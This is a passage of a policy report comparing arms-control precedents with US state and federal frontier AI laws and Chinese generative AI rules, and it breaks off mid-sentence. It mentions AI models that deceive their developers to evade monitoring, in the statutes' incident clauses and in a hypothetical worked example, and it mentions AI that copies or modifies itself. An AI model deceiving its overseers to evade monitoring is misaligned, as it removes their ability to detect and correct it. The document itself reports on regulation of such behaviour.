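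The offer had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, as long as the Soviet Union held back too. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Congress returned to the idea in 1992 and made it law. By then, Gorbachev had declared a second moratorium as part of a much larger exchange.

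### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were the largest set of matched steps in the history of arms control. They began after a failed coup in August 1991, in which Communist hardliners detained Gorbachev for three days. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and its thousands of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller, shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield or the sea) were spread across several republics that might soon be separate countries. American officials worried about who would control the weapons.

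A treaty would have been too slow, since the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons and which the two presidents had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. President George H. W. Bush instead announced his decisions on television on 27 September. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, writes that the Soviet Union and close American allies heard of them only hours earlier and only at the highest level. Bush telephoned Gorbachev, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin and the leaders of France, Britain and Germany and asked for their reactions, but there was no time for detailed consultation.

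The main steps on each side were these:

| Date | Leader | Tactical weapons | Long-range weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | Bush | Destroy all ground-launched warheads; remove weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Take bombers off alert, along with the missiles due for retirement under START; cancel mobile missile projects |
| 5 October 1991 | Gorbachev | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles; remove weapons from ships, submarines and naval aircraft; withdraw air-defence warheads and destroy some of them | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; go down to 5,000 warheads instead of START's 6,000; stop nuclear tests for a year |
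| 28 January 1992 | Bush | No new step | Stop building B-2 bombers after the twentieth; end production of the newest submarine warhead; cancel a small land-based missile |
| 29 January 1992 | Yeltsin | Confirm Gorbachev's pledges; destroy a third of the sea-based weapons, half of the air-defence warheads and half of the air-launched weapons | Stop building heavy bombers; propose a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads for each country |

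The American ground-launched weapons were about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for the Lance missile. Bush publicly urged the Soviet Union to destroy its own, but he didn't make the American withdrawal conditional on this. According to Koch, only two of Bush's proposals required the Soviet Union to reciprocate: talks between the two governments, and a formal agreement that later became the START II treaty. Osgood had recommended this combination of an unconditional step and a public invitation to reciprocate, but he had in mind a much smaller first step than Bush's.

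Gorbachev replied in eight days and matched Bush almost category by category. He went further by offering to move air-launched tactical weapons from front-line units into storage if the United States did the same. Bush wanted to keep American bombs in Europe for NATO and did not match this offer.

Both sides withdrew their weapons quickly. The last Soviet tactical warheads outside Russia left Ukraine in May 1992, and Bush announced in July that the United States had brought back all its ground-launched and naval ones. Destroying the weapons took much longer, and the United States did not dismantle its last nuclear artillery shell until 2003.

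The initiatives provided for no inspections, no exchange of numbers and no agreed way to settle disputes. Outsiders could see some results, such as changes to ships and the disappearance of whole types of unit, but not how many warheads Russia had kept in storage. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads, so nobody abroad could work out how many warheads a promised cut of a third or a half would remove.

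That uncertainty later led to a dispute. Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said in 2004 that Russia had not kept all its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. Russian officials answered that the initiatives were acts of goodwill and not legal obligations. They have since said that Russia cut its tactical stockpile by three-quarters. In the following decade, American officials still estimated that stockpile at up to 2,000 warheads, several times the size of the American one.

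Even if Russia broke some of its promises, the initiatives removed many thousands of weapons from service in the months when the risk of theft or confusion was greatest. They worked mainly because the two governments wanted similar things for their own reasons. Gorbachev and Yeltsin feared losing control of warheads in the other republics. The American army's short-range weapons had lost most of their purpose, because after German reunification they would have landed in Germany or in countries that were no longer enemies. Each government stood to gain from making cuts almost regardless of what the other did, and Bush's announcement mostly gave them a date and a common list of weapons.

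### The 1992 testing law

Gorbachev's one-year halt to nuclear testing, which Yeltsin kept up, gave congressional supporters of a test ban another chance. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* on the House version of a spending bill, the first Bush administration strongly objected to a one-year moratorium and argued that underground testing was essential to a credible deterrent. But the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Bush's home state of Texas, and he signed it on 2 October 1992.

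In 1992, the U.S. Congress adopted the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, named after its Senate sponsors, in *Public Law 102-377*. The amendment banned underground tests for nine months, then allowed no more than 15 over four fiscal years, almost all of them to make warheads safer against accidents. It also required the president to produce a plan for an international test ban by 30 September 1996. After that date, the United States could not test "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

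The last clause put conditional restraint into domestic law. Russia didn't have to sign anything, and any foreign government could read what would end the US limit. The clause would have lifted the prohibition without requiring a test, so the president could still have chosen not to test.

President Clinton used none of the 15 permitted tests. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later and it has never come into force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has done so since. As the Congressional Research Service points out, foreign states have therefore met the law's condition, but American presidents have voluntarily continued the moratorium. The clause was still in force in June 2026 under the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, although it no longer prevents testing.

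The clause stopped mattering because of its wording. A test by any foreign country lifted the ban, so an Indian explosion freed the United States to test new weapons intended for use against Russia. The clause also did not restore the ban once foreign tests had stopped. A government using such a clause to restrain a particular rival would have to name that rival and specify how its own limit could return.

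The moratorium has lasted partly because the United States can maintain its warheads without nuclear tests. Its laboratories use computer models and subcritical experiments, which involve nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2024 the head of the agency responsible for the warheads said there were no technical reasons to test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, says new tests would help Russia and China more than the United States, because the United States has already done far more testing and has better computers.

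By the same reasoning, Russia and China have more to gain from testing, but they have also openly held back. President Putin said in October 2025 that "if tests are conducted by others, we will respond in ..." Trump said around the same time that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. This is better evidence of coordination than anything from 1964, because each leader has publicly tied his country's restraint to what others do. The same conditions could also end the arrangement. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and that the UN's disarmament chief warned of reciprocal tests if any country resumed testing.

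### False alarms and hidden programmes

The accusations concern explosions that may be too small or too well muffled to detect. The United States interprets a test ban as zero yield, meaning no self-sustaining chain reaction. The State Department has said since 2019 that Russia has exceeded this limit, and the Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies report suggesting that Russia and China may consider some very small chain reactions permissible. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a nuclear test in a cavity, which weakens the tremors. The experiment was meant to improve detection of the kind of test that China allegedly conducts in secret. "No tests" was the sort of simple limit that Schelling recommended, but it becomes a matter of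 degree for very small explosions, which are the subject of the dispute.

Misreadings of this kind can end restraint even when both governments are sincere. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke focused on this problem in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). They studied governments that have to bargain through their weapons programmes without knowing exactly what a rival has built or how much it values an advantage.

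Suppose that two governments are both holding back, and each copies what it thinks the other did the year before. Each has a 5% chance in any year of mistaking restraint for racing. The chance that neither makes a mistake in ten years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the arrangement will probably break down even though nobody has cheated. If each government reacted only after seeming to see racing two years in a row, the chance of a false alarm over the ten years would fall below 5%, but a government that really did cheat would have an extra year before the other responded.

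A country can cheat for much longer before it is caught if the activity is easy to hide, as with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers considered them unreliable on the battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they didn't want to encourage poorer countries to develop them. The decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or possessing such weapons but has no inspection system.

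The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

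Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon really had given up germ weapons, but Moscow had no good way to confirm it. The United States lost little by his decision, since its reasons didn't depend on Soviet behaviour, but the decision completely failed to restrain the Soviet Union.

### Why some steps were matched

Whether governments matched each other depended more on what they had to give up than on goodwill. Those that did so in 1963, 1964 and 1991 mostly gave up things they had recently finished using, had too much of, or had come to see as a danger to themselves. Reagan refused to match Gorbachev's testing moratorium because he still wanted the benefits of testing. This is discouraging for AI, because the most capable models are what both governments and their companies want most. The moratorium on nuclear testing since the 1990s is the best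 evidence that restraint can last when it requires a sacrifice, as it has at least for Russia and China.

Being able to check the other side's compliance mattered most where a country could gain by cheating. The United States could detect Soviet atmospheric tests from a distance, and the ban on them has held between the two countries since 1963, but nobody outside could see into Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program. Visibility was not enough to persuade Reagan, however, and the 1991 withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons went ahead without inspections because both governments wanted the weapons gone. A country that is behind also needs some reason to believe that an agreement won't keep it there. The Soviet Union refused a verified halt to fissile production and accepted cuts of its own choosing, which were easier to agree to but much less valuable.

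The leaders also communicated privately. Kennedy's advisers sounded out Moscow before his speech, Johnson and Khrushchev exchanged letters, and Bush telephoned Gorbachev. The successful cases are therefore better evidence about governments that talk without signing an agreement than about governments that never discuss their limits. There are also only a handful of these cases, and historians tend to remember the gestures that the other side matched.

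The most serious objection to applying these lessons to AI is that governments own nuclear weapons, while AI models belong to companies with customers and investors. Bush could order his officers to bring warheads home, but an American president has little legal power to make those companies stop. Workers can also take a warhead apart, whereas a company that promises to delete a model may have a copy on another server, and nobody can recall the weights once the company has published them.

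Part of this contrast is exaggerated. Nobody outside Russia could count its tactical warheads in 1991 to within several thousand. Arms controllers have usually counted larger things, such as missile silos, submarines and reactors, and the closest equivalents for AI are data centres and stocks of advanced chips. The test ban didn't require anyone to count weapons, because it limited an event that others could detect. The public launch of a model is also detectable, so each government can see whether the other's companies are holding one back. Training a model and using it inside the company are much easier to conceal, which makes them closer to germ weapons research, which the Soviet Union hid for almost two decades in buildings that looked like ordinary laboratories.

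## What US law requires of frontier developers

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a law to replace it.

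The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and Illinois have since used its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model in their own statutes. All three states rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must write down how it handles catastrophic risks, publish the plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None of the statutes limits how capable a model can be, and none has a clause like the one in the 1992 nuclear testing law that tied American restraint to what other countries did.

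### Who California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

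The compute total includes compute used to modify the model after the original training run. Suppose a company spends 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the first run and another 0.2 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. An efficient model such as DeepSeek's R1 falls far below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

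The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

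### From training to release

A large developer must first publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then adds, how it guards unreleased weights against theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company sets its own policy on each subject. California does not specify which tests to run or which results should stop a release.

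California law requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promises to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until certain safeguards are ready, releasing such a model without them breaks the law. But the company can change its framework, and even weaken it, without any official's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As the statute is worded, a company could relax its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

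Some duties apply before a model is made public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. State officials may therefore learn something about the stage of development that is easiest to hide. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so foreign governments will not learn about that stage from them.

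A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law sets no waiting period between the report and the release. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

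Developers can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

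### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

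Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report to California even if no one has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to someone's death or injury. This gap is surprising because the same law requires developers to describe how they protect those weights.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting in 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature an annual summary that does not name the companies.

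SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter.

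Only the attorney general can sue over SB 53's safety duties, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. The law does not let the attorney general delay a release or order a model's withdrawal.

### What New York and Illinois add

According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating an amendment. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million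 and $3 million.

California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills generally failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

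The final RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word. The main difference is that a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened.

New York also requires registration. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Unlike a licensing regime, the act gives officials no power to reject a filing because they consider a model dangerous. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Fines for breaching the main safety duties can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

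The regulator is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. It can write rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, so the law could become more demanding without another vote. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor announced the office's first full-time employee in September and suggested that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office has since opened registration, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attorney general set up an enforcement team in November.

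Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts registration on 1 January 2027 and makes the safety framework and annual audit compulsory a year later. Illinois has the same 72-hour limit and maximum fines as New York. It also has whistleblower protections like California's, which New York lacks.

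The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, but it can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

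An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including following its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Auditors may also be hard to find. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify, because financial auditors often lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers often lack experience of formal audits. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the sponsor of New York's act, introduced a bill in May that would also require annual outside checks in that state, by state-accredited verifiers from 2029.

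### Federal attempts to override the states

Most of these duties would disappear if the federal government pre-empted (overrode) the state laws. The Trump administration has tried to do this, but a president can't cancel a state statute by executive order. Pre-emption has to rest on the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised.

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency,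 sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where the two conflict.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override state law this way. By late November, neither the task force's work nor the commission's theory had led to a ruling that settled the question.

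Federal pressure may still have influenced one state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop a broader Colorado AI law, which was aimed partly at discrimination by automated systems. The Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mostly on notices to consumers. The original was not a frontier safety law, but its replacement shows that a lawsuit can matter even if the government never wins it.

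Congress could still pre-empt the state laws, although the Democratic sponsor of the leading House bill now wants to let stricter state rules stand. The three state frontier statutes already let a developer comply with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own if the state finds it at least equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

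### Voluntary federal testing

The administration briefly considered a compulsory check on AI models in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the government was studying an order that would allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, this was the first time the second Trump administration had explored reviewing models before release.

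The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or government clearance for developing or releasing a model.

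Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a company can decline to hand over a model early but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that officials don't have to share the result. The order attaches no duty to the "covered" label, although customers or insurers might treat it as a warning. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration finished the detailed voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check what participating companies have agreed to do.

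CAISI's agreements with developers to test models before release are also voluntary, since no statute required any of the companies to make one. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026.

The federal government used binding powers in an export directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. CSIS dates the directive to 12 June, ten days after the order that ruled out compulsory clearance. The directive restricted who could use the models but did not set a safety standard that Anthropic or its competitors had to meet.

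### A worked example

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion operates in California, New York and Illinois and starts training a model in autumn 2026. It plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than xAI used for Grok 3. Its revenue is four times the legal threshold and its planned compute is three times the compute threshold, so it counts as a large frontier developer under all three states' laws.

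The company releases the model on 1 March 2027. At noon on 10 April, its engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them to avoid monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On 1 June it changes its safety framework in response. Its main duties are as follows:

| When | What the company owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Once training starts | A safety framework, under California law; New York requires one from 2027 and Illinois from 2028 | The public |
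| By 1 January 2027 | Registration and a share of the regulators' costs | New York's AI office and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
| Every three months, unless it sets or agrees another schedule | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services and, from 2027, the New York and Illinois agencies |
| By the release on 1 March 2027 | A transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments | The public |
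| By noon on 13 April 2027 | An incident report | New York's AI office; the Illinois agency and attorney general |
| By 25 April 2027 | An incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| By 1 July 2027 | The changed framework and the reasons for the change | The public |
| From 2028, every year | An independent audit, with a redacted report published within 30 days of receipt | The public; the Illinois agency and attorney general |

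If the deception had put someone in imminent danger, the company would have had to alert a suitable authority by noon on 11 April. It has no obligations to CAISI or the NSA unless it has signed an agreement with them.

The company can do all of the following without breaking the three state laws or defying the June order:

- train a model ten times larger;
- use a new model internally, perhaps to help design its successor, without announcing that the model exists;
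- release a model that did badly in its own safety tests, if its framework allows this and it reports the results honestly;
- publish the model's weights;
- refuse to let any government agency test the model before release.

Under other laws, victims could sue for negligence if a model contributed to a disaster, and the Commerce Department could issue another export directive. But before any harm occurs, the main obstacle to releasing a dangerous model under the state frontier laws is a framework that the company itself wrote and can change.

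## What Chinese law requires of model developers

Chinese developers have less say than American ones over the standard their models must meet. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it against a government committee's list of risks, and the internet regulator, the CAC, must accept the results. But only a public launch triggers this requirement, and most of the tests concern what the chatbot will write.

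### The algorithm registry and the Interim Measures

The oldest binding rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022, created the algorithm registry. The CAC wrote them for software that recommends videos and news stories. A company must register its algorithm within ten working days of launch if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning it could shape what many people think or bring them together to act. The company describes the algorithm and its uses and submits its own risk assessment. In January 2023, a second set of rules extended the registry to software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video.

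The main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They have been in force since 15 August 2023 and cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, including companies that build apps on somebody else's model. The authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

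Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt as long as they don't offer the service to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, experiment on it and use it to write its own software without going through the CAC. The first draft, from April 2023, mentioned both developing generative AI products and using them to serve the public, but the final version dropped the reference to development.

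One other binding rule does cover research. Since December 2023, the science ministry and other bodies have required ethics committees to review certain kinds of sensitive research. Outside experts must then review some of it again, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. A developer's own institution usually runs the first review. The rules set no limit on how capable a model can be.

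Providers covered by the Interim Measures must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. Their services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce banned content, such as material that incites people to overthrow the state. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. If inspectors ask, the provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

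The Interim Measures also commit the state to promoting the industry. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes their promise of "equal emphasis on development and security" and says the government knows these aims can conflict but insists on both.

### From self-assessment to filing

A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and filing as well as registering its algorithm. In practice this applies to any general chatbot open to the public. The usual steps are as follows:

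1. The provider checks its training data and tests the model against a standard written by the committee TC260. It can do this itself or hire an outside firm.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its user agreement and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training data.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to the national CAC.
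4. The national CAC carries out its own review. If it accepts the filing, it publishes the name of the service, and the provider must display the model's name and filing number to users.

This filing procedure works much like a licence, because the provider can't lawfully launch until the CAC has accepted its application. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were questioning models at company offices. An employee of one developer told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months.

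The CAC eventually accepts most services. It had accepted 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. An app that uses a model already on the list needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office, and another 105 services had registered this way. The standard calls for providers to repeat the safety assessment themselves after an important update to a model.

### The tests and the pass marks

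TC260 published the first version of the standard, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept its list of risks and main pass marks. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but officials use it to judge filings, so providers have little choice but to follow it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it regularly, and include a minimum number on each risk:

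| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

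The provider decides how to divide the other 870 questions. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. It then draws samples from all three banks and from its training data:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
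| Answers to the general questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Before collecting data from a source, the provider must also check a sample from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, the provider can't use that source.

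The two refusal tests pull in opposite directions. Suppose a company tests a new chatbot three times, adjusting its filters after each failure:

| | Needed to pass | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000 | 900 or more | 930 | 945 | 940 |
| Refusals out of 300 that it should refuse | 285 or more | 282 | 294 | 288 |
| Refusals out of 300 that it should answer | 15 or fewer | 9 | 21 | 14 |
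| **Result** | | Fails | Fails | Passes |

On the first attempt, the chatbot refuses 94% of the forbidden questions and fails by three answers. The company tightens the filter, and the chatbot then refuses 98% of the forbidden questions but also 7% of the harmless ones. With a third filter, a compromise between the first two, the chatbot passes. The company can now apply to the CAC, whose own testers may still object to some answers.

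### Political content and frontier risk in the tests

At least a fifth of the 2,000 general questions must concern core socialist values. Three of the eight risks in that group are plainly political: subverting the state or the socialist system, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violent or obscene material, which developers in other countries also try to block.

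The refusal questions put more weight on this group. They must cover the values and discrimination groups, with at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in them, but can leave out the other 14 risks. The questions that a model should answer must include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without saying anything the authorities forbid.

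None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The standard doesn't require a question about making a pathogen, though one could come under terrorism or harm to other people's health. TC260-003 did tell providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

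The pass marks would also be a poor way to catch rare but catastrophic answers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 general questions ask for help with a pathogen, and the model gives full and accurate instructions every time. If its other answers are acceptable, it scores 98% and passes easily. The forbidden questions are a stricter test, but a model can answer 15 of the 300 and still pass. An average makes sense for offensive remarks, where a few failures do limited harm, but a single set of accurate instructions for making a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.

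The assessment also covers the whole service, including keyword filters that the company runs around the model. The published weights don't include those filters. This may partly explain why a Chinese company can run a tightly controlled chatbot in China while its downloaded model answers sensitive biology questions, as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

Even so, the filing system lets the CAC keep a public service from launching until it passes a test, a power no American agency has. If TC260 added questions about pathogens or hacking and demanded a perfect score on them, the CAC could enforce the change through its existing procedure, though the agency would still need outside experts to judge the answers.

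### Labels, larger fines and the missing AI law

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models produce with two kinds of mark. One is noticeable to people, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and records that the content is AI-generated, which provider it came from and its reference number. Social media platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it. If they find no mark but detect signs of AI, they must label the post as suspected AI content.

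A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The rules should make fraud and fake news easier to trace, but they do not affect whether a model can help with a weapon.

China's legislature first added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an October 2025 amendment. Under the new article, in force since 1 January 2026, the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and promises to improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article gives developers no specific duty.

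The amendment's larger fines matter more to companies. The Interim Measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for most of their penalties, and the amended law raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations. That is small for a large technology company, which would usually lose far more from an order to suspend its service.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. The CAC and other ministries have kept issuing separate rules for particular uses, including companion chatbots. They can write such rules quickly and revise them when the technology changes, but no statute yet gives an agency clear authority over the training of a dangerous model.

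### The proposed export limits

Until October 2026, none of these rules distinguished a frontier model from a weaker one. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM, or 商务部 in Chinese) and the science ministry then published Announcement No. 48, dated 16 October, which proposes limits on exporting the most advanced Chinese AI (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or can export only with a licence. Of the additions, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

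A large model would count as restricted technology if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗:

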